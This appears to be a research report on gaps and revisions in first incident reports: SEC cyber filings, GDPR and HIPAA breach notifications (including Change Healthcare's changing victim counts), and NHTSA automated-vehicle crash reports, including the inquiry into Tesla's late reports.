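Companies followed the staff's advice of May 2024. Seventeen companies disclosed incidents under Item 1.05 in the five months before the advice, and nine did in the seven months after it. The number disclosing under Item 8.01 rose from six in 2024 before the advice to 28 after it.

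Over the same period, Item 1.05 filings seemed to become more informative. Two of the 17 earlier companies reported a material impact in their first filing, compared with five of the nine later ones. Greenberg Traurig also noticed more detail about the affected systems and data. This could have happened without companies getting better at investigating within a few days, because those that did not yet know whether an incident was material now had a reason to file under Item 8.01 instead. Their departure alone would raise the share of Item 1.05 filings that said whether the incident was material. Greenberg Traurig found the Item 8.01 filings considerably shorter, with only a general outline of the incident.

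Some incidents are never reported under Item 1.05, so a search limited to that item misses them. The medical equipment maker Stryker disclosed a cyber incident under Item 8.01 on 11 March 2026, when it had not determined whether a material impact was likely. The next day it described the disruption to its operations under Item 7.01, which companies use to share information with all investors at once. The sec-api.io guide reports that no Item 1.05 filing followed.

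*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a search for Item 1.05 misses. A language model read 292,984 Form 8-K filings from January 2022 to June 2026 and labelled each one by what had happened, whichever item the company used. The model had to support every label with a quotation, and software checked that the quotation came from the filing. The model labelled 309 filings as cybersecurity incidents, of which only 48 carried Item 1.05.

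Dolphin and colleagues found that roughly two thirds of the labelled filings made since the rule took effect used other items, mainly 8.01, which leaves about a third under Item 1.05. Over the full period, the share under Item 1.05 is 16% (48 of 309), but this understates its use because the item did not exist for almost the first two years of the data.

That estimate depends on the labels being right. Dolphin and colleagues used a stronger model to check a sample of 5,125 labels covering all 119 of their event types. By that check, 73% of labels were correct after adjusting for the make-up of the sample. Among labels with the highest quality score, 96% were correct. They do not report a separate figure for cyber incidents, so some of the 309 may be mislabelled. They also counted filings, and one incident can produce several. Still, the labelling errors would have to be heavily skewed in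 one direction for the true share to be a large majority rather than a third.

More recent tallies differ on how many companies have used Item 1.05. Debevoise counted 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five in both groups, in a May 2026 update, according to ComplianceHub.wiki (2026). *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a page from the data vendor edgar.tools, lists 48 companies under Item 1.05 by mid-June.

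The few weeks between the two counts cannot explain a difference of 19 companies. The lower count, 29, looks low. Debevoise had already found 26 companies by the end of 2024, so 29 would mean only three more in almost 17 months, yet at least three (iRhythm, River Financial and the drug maker Amgen) filed under the item in June and July 2026 alone. The figure of 29 also comes from ComplianceHub.wiki, a second-hand source that wrongly says the SEC has set no timeline for amendments. The vendor's count of 48 is uncertain too, because the vendor uses AI to extract its data and the 71 "incidents" it lists at those companies may include amendments. An exact number would require counting the filings in the SEC's database.

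Both sets of Debevoise figures suggest that few voluntary disclosures are followed by mandatory ones. Three companies had gone from Item 8.01 to Item 1.05 by the end of 2024, and five of the 50 companies in the later count had used both items. Most incidents first reported under Item 8.01 therefore do not lead to a second filing that must meet Item 1.05's content requirements, and investors may get only a voluntary update or nothing more.

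### The current status of the rule

Item 1.05 appears to still be in force and unchanged in early December 2026, but five financial trade associations, including the American Bankers Association, asked the SEC to repeal it on 10 April 2026. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) reports that they argued, among other things, that the deadline leads to premature disclosures. If the SEC keeps the item, they want it to cover only incidents that cause actual harm and material disruption, and they want legal protection for forward-looking statements in the filings.

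The associations were answering a request for comment from SEC chair Paul Atkins, who is reviewing what companies must disclose. According to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to propose changes in October 2026 to "rationalize disclosure practices". The agenda's short description does not mention cyber incidents. The SEC proposed a large change to its disclosure rules on 13 November, but WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) shows that it concerns executives' and directors' pay.

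The narrower definition would affect research on first reports even if the SEC kept Instruction 2 and the amendment deadline unchanged. A theft of customer data that interrupted no services might no longer require an Item 1.05 filing. The company could still disclose the theft under Item 8.01, but it would not have to state which facts were missing or supply them later.

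## Personal data breach notifications and the count of people affected

A company that does not have to tell investors about a theft of customer data may still have to notify a privacy regulator. Privacy laws call for the number of people affected, which Item 1.05 does not, and companies can take more than a year to settle that number after a large breach. Europe's rules give them several legitimate ways to notify the regulator without a final number. The US federal health department publishes the numbers it receives, so outsiders can see what organisations enter before they have finished counting.

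### How a phased notification works

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities and publishes guidance on applying the GDPR. Under its Guidelines 9/2022, a controller is aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller that has only received a warning may investigate for a short time before the 72 hours begin.

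The guidelines give the example of a customer who receives an email from someone impersonating the controller. The email contains genuine details of how the customer uses the service, which suggests an intrusion. If the customer complains on Monday and the controller finds the intrusion at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the notification is due by 10 a.m. on Saturday. The EDPB expects the investigation to start as soon as possible and warns that a slow response could count as a failure to notify, so the controller cannot gain time by delaying it.

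By Saturday the controller may know that the intruder reached the customer database, but not how many entries were copied. The EDPB advises it to notify anyway with an approximate number, and calls phased notification "a safe way" to comply while the extent of a breach is unclear. It also recommends that the controller tell the authority in the first notification that some information is missing and will follow.

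The authority should then agree with the controller how and when the controller will send the rest. This is looser than the SEC's four-day deadline for amendments. European notifications have no standard interval between versions because each authority can agree a different schedule for each case.

Phased reporting can begin one step earlier, with a supplier. The EDPB recommends that a processor alert the controller promptly and pass on details as it finds them. In principle, the controller counts as aware of the breach once the processor has told it. A processor has to inform each of its clients, so an intrusion at a payroll company with 300 clients could produce 300 notifications, all incomplete until the same investigation is finished.

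A first report may describe a breach that never happened. In another of the EDPB's examples, a controller notifies the authority within 72 hours that it has lost a USB key holding a copy of some customers' personal data. The controller later finds the key misfiled on its premises and asks the authority to amend the notification. The authority can then record that no breach occurred, and the controller faces no penalty for the false alarm. Early notice is useful because a controller that loses an unencrypted key often cannot find out whether a stranger has read it, and might never notify if it waited for certainty.

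### The Board's 2026 template

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026) would give national authorities a common form for breach notifications. The Board adopted it as a consultation draft on 8 June 2026. It invited comments until 5 August on its consultation page, *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), and was then to decide when authorities should start using the form.

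The controller first marks the notification as new or as a follow-up, then chooses "complete", "incomplete" or "withdraw". The "withdraw" option appears only for follow-ups and requires a reason, such as the notification being a duplicate. A follow-up must also include the original notification's ID, so analysts would not have to match versions by name and date.

Choosing "incomplete" makes extra answers available. A controller that marks its notification as complete cannot select the answers in the middle column below.

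| Field | If the answer is still to come | If the answer is an estimate or cannot be found |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the breach | "To be determined" | Estimated dates, with an explanation of the estimate; "Cannot be determined" |
| Whether data got out | "To be determined" | "Likely", without evidence; "Not possible to assess" |
| Cause | "To be determined" | "Unknown" |
| Number of people | "Number to be determined" | "Approximate number"; "Number cannot be determined" |
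| Kinds of data | "Not yet known" | No such option |
| Likely consequences | "Under assessment" | No such option |
| Level of risk to people | "Additional information is needed" | No such option |

The two right-hand columns distinguish two kinds of missing answer that a single "unknown" box would combine. "To be determined" means that the controller expects to have an answer later, so the authority knows to ask for it. "Cannot be determined" means that the controller does not expect to find one, perhaps because the server kept no logs. Neither option shows how thoroughly the controller has investigated, although the form has text boxes where the controller could explain.

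Other mandatory fields have no option to answer later. They include the controller's name, contact details, when the controller became aware of the breach, how it discovered the breach, and whether the problem was disclosure, alteration or loss of access. The controller must also describe the systems involved, the protections in place and its response so far. Most organisations should have these facts on the first day, except perhaps a full list of systems.

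In the draft form, a notification marked "complete" can apparently leave the severity of the impact "to be determined", because the form does not restrict that answer to incomplete notifications. An authority that counted only the notifications marked "incomplete" would therefore miss some notifications that lack information. The question about reasons for lateness also has an error in its formula, which, as written, would show the question to controllers who are on time and hide it from those who are late.

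A third problem is that the form could force controllers to enter a number of records even when they do not know it. The form requires the number of people only from a controller that has chosen "exact number" or "approximate number", but it marks the number of records as mandatory without that condition. A note tells designers to take the previous answer into account, but an authority could overlook it. The draft does warn controllers against writing just "500" for records, because that could mean five kinds of data about 100 people or 100 kinds of data about five people, which would carry different risks.

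The form has no dedicated field for the date a controller learned a new fact. Late follow-ups would be as hard to spot as late amendments to SEC filings, unless the controller volunteered the date in its comments on the timeline.

Under this template, the controller with the missing USB key would first file a new, incomplete notification. It would select "device lost or stolen", give an approximate number of customers and mark whether data got out as "to be determined". After finding the key, it would file a follow-up, choose "withdraw" and explain why. Anyone measuring corrections should count withdrawals separately, because deleting them would hide false alarms, and treating every field in them as an error would exaggerate how much the controller got wrong.

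### What the Irish regulator found

*Data Breach Trends from the First Year of the GDPR* (2019) counted 5,818 notifications to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in the year from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. Thirteen percent (about 750) arrived too late. About 4% (some 230) turned out not to be personal data breaches, so false alarms are a small but regular part of early reporting.

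The Commission also listed "inadequate reporting" among the recurring problems, along with difficulty in rating risk, but gave no figure for either. It did not publish how many notifications were incomplete at first, how many controllers sent a follow-up, or how many had left the number of people open. The review therefore cannot supply a completeness rate or a fill rate. (The same regulator later penalised Meta over a notification that lacked information the company could have included.)

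Even with those figures, an overall rate would be a poor guide to how complete reports of cyberattacks are. In 83% of the Irish cases somebody had disclosed data without authorisation, typically by sending an email or letter to the wrong person, and only 7% were cyber incidents. A clerk who posts a bank statement to the wrong address can usually fill in the whole form that afternoon. Thousands of such cases would make first reports look very complete, even if nearly all the reports on hacking had large gaps. Authorities that adopt the Board's template could avoid this problem by counting complete and incomplete notifications separately for each type of incident.

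### The proposal to allow 96 hours

The 72-hour deadline still applies, but the EU may lengthen it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would give controllers 96 hours. It would also raise the threshold for notifying the authority to breaches likely to pose a high risk to people.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept both changes and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two institutions must then agree on a text, so the details could still change. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that governments want each country to run its own reporting portal instead of the single EU portal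 the Commission proposed.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor favour the longer deadline and the higher threshold, according to *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB's announcement of their joint opinion. They expect the two changes to reduce paperwork significantly without weakening people's protection. The extra day would give controllers more time to gather information, assess the breach and work out whether they need to notify, as Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* explains.

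An extra day probably won't change the content of first reports much. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects "very little difference for most companies", because early notifications will stay general and the detail will follow later, as it does now. This seems plausible because forensic work takes weeks. Some companies would not gain the full day. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that a company also subject to NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, could still have to report the same incident under that law within 24 hours.

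The higher threshold could change the data much more. Many notifications about misdirected letters would drop out, so complicated attacks would make up a larger share of the smaller total. First reports might then look less complete on average even if no controller had become worse at reporting. Some might also arrive later. A controller that cannot yet rule out a risk currently has to notify, but under the new test it could argue that it has not yet found a high risk. The Irish regulator had already noticed difficulties with rating risk.

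### Why so many US health breaches affect exactly 500 people

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health information. HIPAA applies to "covered entities", such as hospitals and health insurers, and to their suppliers ("business associates"). According to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, a covered entity must notify the department within 60 days of discovering a breach that affects 500 or more people. For a smaller breach, it has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year.

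HHS lists breaches affecting 500 or more people on a public website, the breach portal. Since 500 is the smallest number that puts a breach on the list, it is a convenient placeholder. Some organisations enter 501 instead, perhaps because they must also alert the news media when a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state.

Vanwyk (2024), in *A Note About 500 Breach "Markers"*, counted these entries for Bluesight, a company that publishes an annual report on US health data breaches. At the end of 2023, 53 reports from that year still had 500 or 501 in the field. By September 2024, organisations had replaced the number in only 15 of them (28%), leaving 38 unchanged. Another 36 reports from 2019 to 2022 still showed 500. Of the 488 reports from 2024, 49 (10%) showed 500 on 12 September.

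The 28% understates how often organisations replace placeholders, because it leaves out every organisation that entered 500 in 2023 and replaced it before the end of the year. The 10% has a similar weakness, because it counts only the placeholders still there on the day Bluesight looked. Some breaches may also have affected exactly 500 people, although it is extremely unlikely that 49 of 488 did. Nine of the older cases with a published HHS closing statement were ransomware attacks, and Vanwyk suspects that at least these nine each affected more than 500 patients.

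HHS tells organisations that are uncertain of the number to provide an estimate and send updates if they learn more. Vanwyk thinks entering a placeholder follows this guidance, which seems a generous reading. If attackers get into a hospital system holding 80,000 patient files, "up to 80,000" would be a rough estimate, while patients and researchers would learn almost nothing from a placeholder of 500. HHS does tolerate the practice, though. Its staff discuss each report with the organisation and check its accuracy before publishing it, usually within 14 days, and entries of 500 still reach the portal.

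It is less clear what HHS does about placeholders that nobody replaces. The news site DataBreaches.net asked the department several times and then filed a freedom of information request, but according to Vanwyk it had received no substantive reply. Figures from state regulators can't reliably supply the missing counts, because most states do not separate patients from other consumers.

The European template would remove most of the reason for this habit, because a controller that has not counted the people affected can select "number to be determined" and leave the number blank. The US portal's public column of numbers shows no equivalent, so readers have to guess which entries of 500 are actual counts.

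### Change Healthcare's four figures

The best-known placeholder figure came from Change Healthcare, a claims processor. Its parent, UnitedHealth, told investors about the attack on 21 February 2024. Change filed its breach report with HHS almost five months later, and its figures then rose as follows.

| Date | Figure given to HHS | What the figure counted |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | 500 | "Approximate number of individuals affected", a placeholder |
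| 22 October 2024 | About 100 million | Notices sent to individuals |
| 24 January 2025 | About 190 million | People affected; Change had sent about 130 million notices |
| 31 July 2025 | About 192.7 million | People affected |

The second figure, 100 million, is easy to misread. *Change Healthcare data breach victim count rises to 193 million* (McKeon, 2025) describes it as UnitedHealth's initial estimate of the people affected, and many readers of the portal would have thought the same. According to HHS, it was the approximate number of notices Change had sent by October. The apparent jump from 100 million to 190 million therefore compares notices sent with people affected. The number of notices grew by about 30% between October and January, and the number of people affected grew by 1.4% between January and July. In its account, HHS does not say how many people Change thought in October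 had been affected.

The portal made the mistake more likely because it overwrote the original figure of 500 but kept the original submission date. An October 2024 copy of the portal, HHS's *Cases Currently Under Investigation*, lists 100,000,000 under "Individuals Affected" next to the date 19 July, so Change seemed to have reported 100 million victims in July.

The first update came 95 days after the first report, just outside a 90-day comparison window, and the final figure came after 377 days.

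One such entry can distort a year's statistics. In its report to Congress on 2024 breaches, HHS put the number of people affected by large hacking incidents at 241,582,022. Change's final figure is about 80% of that total. If the placeholder had remained, the total would have been closer to 49 million.

### Why the count keeps moving

An organisation that has lost a database usually has files in which the same person may appear many times, rather than a list of the people in it. In a lawsuit against Change and UnitedHealth, the Iowa Attorney General describes Change as handling claims for around 900,000 physicians, 67,000 pharmacies and 5,500 hospitals. A patient who saw two doctors and collected a prescription could be in Change's files three times.

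Removing such duplicates requires recognising when two entries belong to the same person. Change tried to do this, but told state attorneys general that "complete deduplication was not feasible" because names were spelled in different ways. If a pharmacy lists "Catherine Lee" and a hospital lists "Katherine Lee", with no shared identification number, a computer may count two people. Merging the entries could leave out a real victim if they are different people. McKeon's report suggests that even the final figure of 192.7 million counts some people more than once, so it is best described as approximate.

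Reviewing the files also takes time. Change began mailing notices in August 2024, almost six months after the attack. *Change Healthcare mails 1st data breach notifications*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the first batch in Texas went to 250 people, and that the company was sending letters on a rolling basis because of the "volume and complexity of the data". A count of letters sent during such a review mainly measures how much of the review is finished. The count can also remain permanently below the number of victims. In July 2025 Change told New Hampshire's attorney general that it could not find addresses for all the patients affected there, according to Becker's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*.

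A third complication is that much of the data belonged to Change's clients. Under HIPAA, the client is ultimately responsible for notification but may delegate it to its supplier, and only one of them has to notify HHS and the people affected. Most of the people in Change's total came from clients that had delegated notification, but about 1.3 million were attributed to clients that had not delegated the notification of regulators. If those clients filed their own reports, adding their numbers to Change's 192.7 million would count some patients twice.

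The clients' deadlines also depended on Change, because HHS decided that a client's 60 days would not start until the client had received the information it needed from Change or UnitedHealth. A hospital could therefore file on time more than a year after the February 2024 attack, and a researcher who measured its delay from the attack would wrongly conclude that it had been slow.

Companies sometimes revise their counts down. In April 2025 Change told Iowa's attorney general that it had sent 2,193,253 notice letters to addresses in the state. In June it revised the number to 2,165,340, a drop of 1.3%. The correction is small for data on this scale, but it shows that an exact count can still be provisional.

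A drop in the count matters more when it crosses a legal threshold. A copy of the portal's data hosted by Wolfram includes a case note on a breach that further investigation found to involve only about 260 people. The organisation must have reported at least 500 for the breach to be listed. With an accurate count, it could have waited until after the end of the year to notify HHS, and the breach would not have appeared on the public portal.

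## Automated-vehicle crash reports with unknown fields

A hospital that has not counted the affected patients may enter 500 on the US health breach portal. By contrast, a car manufacturer that does not know whether anyone was hurt in a crash can answer "unknown" on NHTSA's form, so readers can count the reports that lack this information. But few people have published such counts, and the crash data contain errors, including some that NHTSA introduced while preparing the files.

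### From a crash to a published report

Once a company has notice of a crash, its staff check whether the crash meets the order's criteria, including whether the automation was engaged. NHTSA counts a system as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on and it did not activate, so a report can name a system that was not steering at the moment of impact.

NHTSA estimates that a report takes about two hours to complete: an hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. The agency's analysts spend about 15 minutes on most of the reports they receive, according to its supporting statement.

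A company cannot edit a report after submitting it. To update a five-day report, an employee opens a copy of the latest version, changes the relevant answers and submits the copy as a new version. The old answers carry over, so an "unknown" stays unless somebody replaces it.

Companies have a routine duty to update only five-day reports. NHTSA expects about 5,425 first reports of ADS crashes a year, and it expects 2,615 of them (48%) to be monthly reports on less serious crashes, which fall outside that duty. NHTSA still wants companies to correct errors they find in the monthly reports. If a company learned that one of these crashes had sent someone to hospital, it would presumably have to file a five-day report.

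### Why each source leaves different gaps

What a company can put in its first report depends largely on who or what told it about the crash.

| Source | What it usually supplies | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the car (telemetry) | Air bag deployment; often whether the automation was engaged | Injuries, seat belts, road surface |
| Customer complaint | The customer's account of the crash | Technical data; sometimes any mention of the automation |
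| Police record | The scene and the people involved | Whether the car had automation, and at what level |
| Insurance claim or lawsuit | Alleged injuries and damage | Technical data; it may also arrive months later |

An air bag signal arrives quickly because it comes from a sensor in the car, but it contains no information about the passengers or the road.

Complaints have the opposite weakness. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), which covers the first ten months of Level 2 data, explains that some crashes may never enter the data because the owner did not mention the automation and the car recorded too little to show whether it was on.

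Police records rarely help establish whether an automated system was engaged. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) examined Texas, where the police crash form has a field for the level of automation. Between March 2023 and July 2024, officers recorded automation in only 4,645 vehicles, or 0.23% of those in crashes, far below what insurance data on vehicle features would suggest. The level was unknown for 48% of those 4,645 vehicles. A manufacturer that relies on a police record may know that the driver went to hospital but not whether its system was engaged.

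### What the published counts show

The clearest count of unknown answers is for injuries in Level 2 crashes. By 15 May 2022, 12 companies had reported 392 such crashes to NHTSA, 294 of them (75%) without an injury severity. NHTSA explains that the company's source of crash data may contain no injury information.

NHTSA used the latest version of each report, so these 294 gaps remained after any updates. The first versions probably had more. Some of the crashes were only weeks old, though, which left little time to update their reports.

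The missing answers make the injury figures hard to use. Of the 98 crashes with a known severity, 11 killed or seriously injured someone. That is 11% of those crashes but 3% of all 392, and neither percentage is a good estimate of how often reported Level 2 crashes cause serious harm. The 11% is probably too high, because deaths are more likely than minor injuries to lead to lawsuits or news stories that reveal the severity. The 3% assumes that nobody was killed or seriously injured in the other 294 crashes.

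Deseret News' *What the first large-scale study on self-driving car crashes reveals* fairly called the quality of these data poor, but wrongly described them as 367 crashes and 392 reports. NHTSA counted 392 crashes, of which 367 took place between July 2021 and 15 May 2022. The other 25 either happened earlier or had no date, and NHTSA did not say how many fell into each group.

There does not seem to be an equivalent published count for injuries in ADS crashes, or a full list of unknown answers by field for either kind of system. Later studies mostly mention unknowns because they had to do something about them:

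- *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) used ADS reports of crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. After removing duplicates, records without a valid injury label and records that lacked other necessary data, it had 1,477 crashes.
- *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combined ADS and Level 2 reports from 2021 to 2025. It removed records with a blank road type, then those in which the other party's movement was blank or unknown, and finally those with a blank or unknown injury severity.
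- *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) combined 2,703 ADS and Level 2 records from 2021 to July 2024. Its description of the data lists "unknown" as a value for road surface, next to "dry" and "wet".

Removing incomplete records may over-represent companies with good data. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* also removed crashes marked "No Injuries Reported" in its final step. That suited its purpose of choosing test scenarios, but it would be wrong for estimating how often crashes hurt people. If an analyst instead keeps "unknown" as a category, software that searches for patterns can treat it as a type of road surface. It might then link "unknown" surfaces with Level 2 crashes only because Level 2 manufacturers often lack the information.

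*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a presentation from NHTSA, used 1,493 unique ADS crashes from about the same period as the 1,477. The two teams selected crashes in different ways, so the gap of 16 is not a count of crashes that lacked usable data.

### How often companies fill the gaps

NHTSA estimates that companies may need to update 9% of their five-day reports on Level 2 crashes (333 of 3,704 a year) and 4% of those on ADS crashes (112 of 2,810). It prepared these figures to calculate the paperwork burden, but they also give a rough idea of how often first reports change.

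The two low percentages probably have different causes. ADS vehicles tend to carry many sensors and cameras and send back detailed data, so a company can often answer most questions the first time. A Level 2 manufacturer may have many unanswered questions and no one who can answer them.

By a rough calculation, updates could fill only a small share of the missing injury severities. If 75% of the 3,704 Level 2 reports still lacked an injury severity, the 333 updates could fill at most 12% of the 2,778 gaps. The 75% comes from 2022, when the reporting criteria were different, so the share could be lower now. But it would have to be far lower for 333 updates to fill most of the gaps.

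### Companies with rich and poor telemetry

Tesla, Honda and Subaru reported the most Level 2 crashes in NHTSA's 2022 summary. NHTSA warned that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. The summary charts companies and injuries separately, so it does not show which companies left the injury field unknown most often.

A manufacturer can take weeks to learn about even a fatal crash involving its cars. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system, citing an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, from a social media post, and about the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but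 it had not designed its data collection programmes to transmit crash data.

Better telemetry can make a company's crash reports look less complete. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. The first company's cars send a signal after 90 of them, and the company learns whether anyone was hurt in 30. The second company's cars send nothing. It hears about 20 crashes from owners and lawyers, who say whether anyone was hurt in 16. The injury field is filled in for 33% of the first company's reports and 80% of the second's, even though the first company reported 70 more crashes to NHTSA and provided injury information for nearly twice as many.

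A completeness rate therefore needs to accompany an estimate of how many crashes the company missed, which is much harder to obtain. Crash totals have a similar problem, because companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the reports are useful for monitoring incidents but cannot show which system is safer without a separate measure of exposure, such as distance driven.

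### Errors in the reports and in the published files

The separate totals for ADS and Level 2 systems call for caution because companies have confused the two and because NHTSA has changed how it sorts the reports. Its charts used to group reports by whether the company said the vehicle was equipped with an ADS, and now group them by which system was engaged. A vehicle equipped with one system can be using another, so part of any difference between the old and new charts may come from the change in sorting.

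NHTSA's charts leave out a crash when the field for whether the vehicle had an automated driving system (ADS) is blank. In 2022, NHTSA noted that its Level 2 injury chart was missing one fatal crash for this reason. The chart showed six fatal crashes, and the missing one may have been a seventh.

NHTSA leaves a report out of its charts if the report's latest version lists the engaged system as "Unknown, see Narrative", according to a June 2026 copy of the agency's page. NHTSA publishes these reports in a separate download called "Other". Anyone counting unknown answers needs to include that download, because the ADS and Level 2 files contain almost no reports where the type of system is uncertain.

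The narrative may not resolve the uncertainty either. Companies can claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the confidential parts of a narrative. But in 2026 IIHS, the insurers' research institute, asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting whole narratives, and questioned why they redact road names that other crash databases publish. If a company answers "Unknown, see Narrative" and redacts the narrative, the public can't see the explanation.

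A redaction does not mean that NHTSA has accepted the company's claim, because the agency withholds the text until it rules. (Cruise's narrative of an October 2023 crash had a different defect: it left out something the company already knew.)

Even readable answers can be vague. IIHS found that "minor damage" sometimes clearly meant a scratched bumper and at other times seemed to mean something closer to a broken rear windshield. The form also lacks a standard code for crash type, so a team at NHTSA had to review the data on the 1,493 ADS crashes in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) to determine their types.

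Many records describe events that a crash researcher would exclude. In preparing a study comparing highly automated vehicles with human drivers, IIHS excluded 25% of the unique records it examined because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving the vehicle manually, or there had been no crash. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be less severe than those people typically report to the police, which left about 17% of the original records. NHTSA deliberately collects some minor crashes and includes cases in which a driver took over seconds before impact, so the other 83% were not necessarily errors.

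Unknown answers can also hide duplicate reports. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* checked possible duplicates by comparing details such as timing, vehicle movements and injury severity. If one company reports a minor injury and another lists the severity of the same crash as "unknown", a strict comparison could count the crash twice.

NHTSA has also made mistakes when publishing the data. According to its change log, the first release, in June 2022, cut off some narratives because they contained invalid characters. A system problem kept a report by the robotaxi company Zoox out of the March 2023 release, according to the April entry. For part of 2023, different versions of the same report could appear in different files. An analyst who compares successive downloads could mistake NHTSA's corrections for revisions by the companies, and should use the report version number to tell them apart.

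NHTSA says on its website that it publishes crash information as companies submit it, apart from redactions and a few fields the agency generates. Researchers sometimes assume that the agency has checked more than it has. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023), for example, describes NHTSA as having manually verified each crash record.

### What NHTSA changed in 2025, and why

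NHTSA issued the third amendment to its order on 24 April 2025. The main changes affect what first reports contain and how often a second version follows.

| Situation | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user | First report within one day and an update within ten | First report within five days |
| New information about a five-day crash | Update for anything materially new or different | Update only if it concerns one of nine named fields |
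| Nothing to report in a month | Company files a report confirming this | No report |
| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both may have to report | One reports, unless the other has materially different information |
| A Level 2 crash whose only serious consequence is a tow | Reportable | Not reportable |

NHTSA concluded that the longer deadline would ease the burden on companies without making the reports less useful for investigations. It did not want to wait much longer than five days because it believed later reports would increase the risk of losing valuable information.

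The agency also found that duplicate reports added little to its investigations and sometimes confused staff who could not immediately tell that they already knew about the crash. The changes, along with a shorter form and fewer reportable minor crashes, should cut annual paperwork by 39%, from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

These reasons make sense for a regulator that wants to know which crashes to investigate, but dropping the ten-day update is a disadvantage for anyone who wants complete data. The fixed date gave companies an occasion to look at the report again, even though the order did not require them to seek new facts. Now an injury can stay listed as unknown unless someone happens to tell the company about it.

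It is unclear whether the extra four days make first reports more accurate. The commenters' argument that the one-day deadline led to mistakes is plausible, but NHTSA's explanation of the amendment includes no comparison of error rates. Comparing reports from before and after June 2025 would not settle the question, because the amendment also changed which crashes companies report, removed fields from the form and reduced the number of updates. A fairer test would use only crashes that had to be reported both before and after the amendment, such as those in which someone went to hospital, and compare only the fields that appear on both forms.

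### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, soon after the amendment took effect, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla had met the older deadlines (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Shepardson covered the announcement two days later (*US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*, 2025). The inquiry is an "audit query", which checks whether a company has complied with its legal duties.

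NHTSA (2025) identified numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. The preliminary explanation for the delays was a problem with Tesla's data collection, which the company said it had fixed.

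In its first letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 25 September, NHTSA lists 123 reports and asks Tesla when the company first received notice of each crash. This is the central legal question because a report filed six months after a crash is on time if the company learned about the crash in the week it filed.

Whether Tesla had notice of a crash may depend on where the data stopped. NHTSA had preliminary information that faulty communication modules in some cars had affected what Tesla received. If a car never sent the data, Tesla might have had no notice from that source. If the data reached Tesla's computers but its software failed to flag the crash, Tesla's position would be weaker, because the order defines notice to include vehicle reports and information from any internal source. Tesla could reply that no employee knew. NHTSA asked in its letter when the first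 employee found out, so it evidently considers that date relevant too.

NHTSA sent a revised letter under the same number, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), on 10 October. In it, the agency says it understands that some data sources had not been identifying crashes as intended and that Tesla had begun searching the older data for reportable incidents, and asks whether Tesla has finished. If not, the number of reported crashes in earlier months could still rise, and an analyst who treated those months as complete could undercount them.

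The letter also shows that an answered field can contain very little information. In the late reports, Tesla described its source of notice with phrases such as "Other: Internal Data Process Review" and "Other: Data Privacy Request", and NHTSA asked what these meant. Each phrase counts as an answer under the marking scheme for first reports, although even the regulator could not tell from it how Tesla had learned of the crash.

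In September NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every reportable crash it had learned of from a consumer claim but had not reported. In its October letter, NHTSA replaced that demand with questions about Tesla's process, including what Tesla does when the car's data don't support a customer's allegation. The order requires a report based on an allegation alone, so a company that waited for its telemetry to confirm the customer's account would violate it. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered in September.

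Tesla sent its initial response on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated the same day, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the response permanently confidential, arguing that they would reveal how its vehicles transmit data and how it finds and investigates incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or closed the inquiry since then, so no violation has been established, although the delay between the crashes and the reports has. If NHTSA finds violations, the order provides for penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

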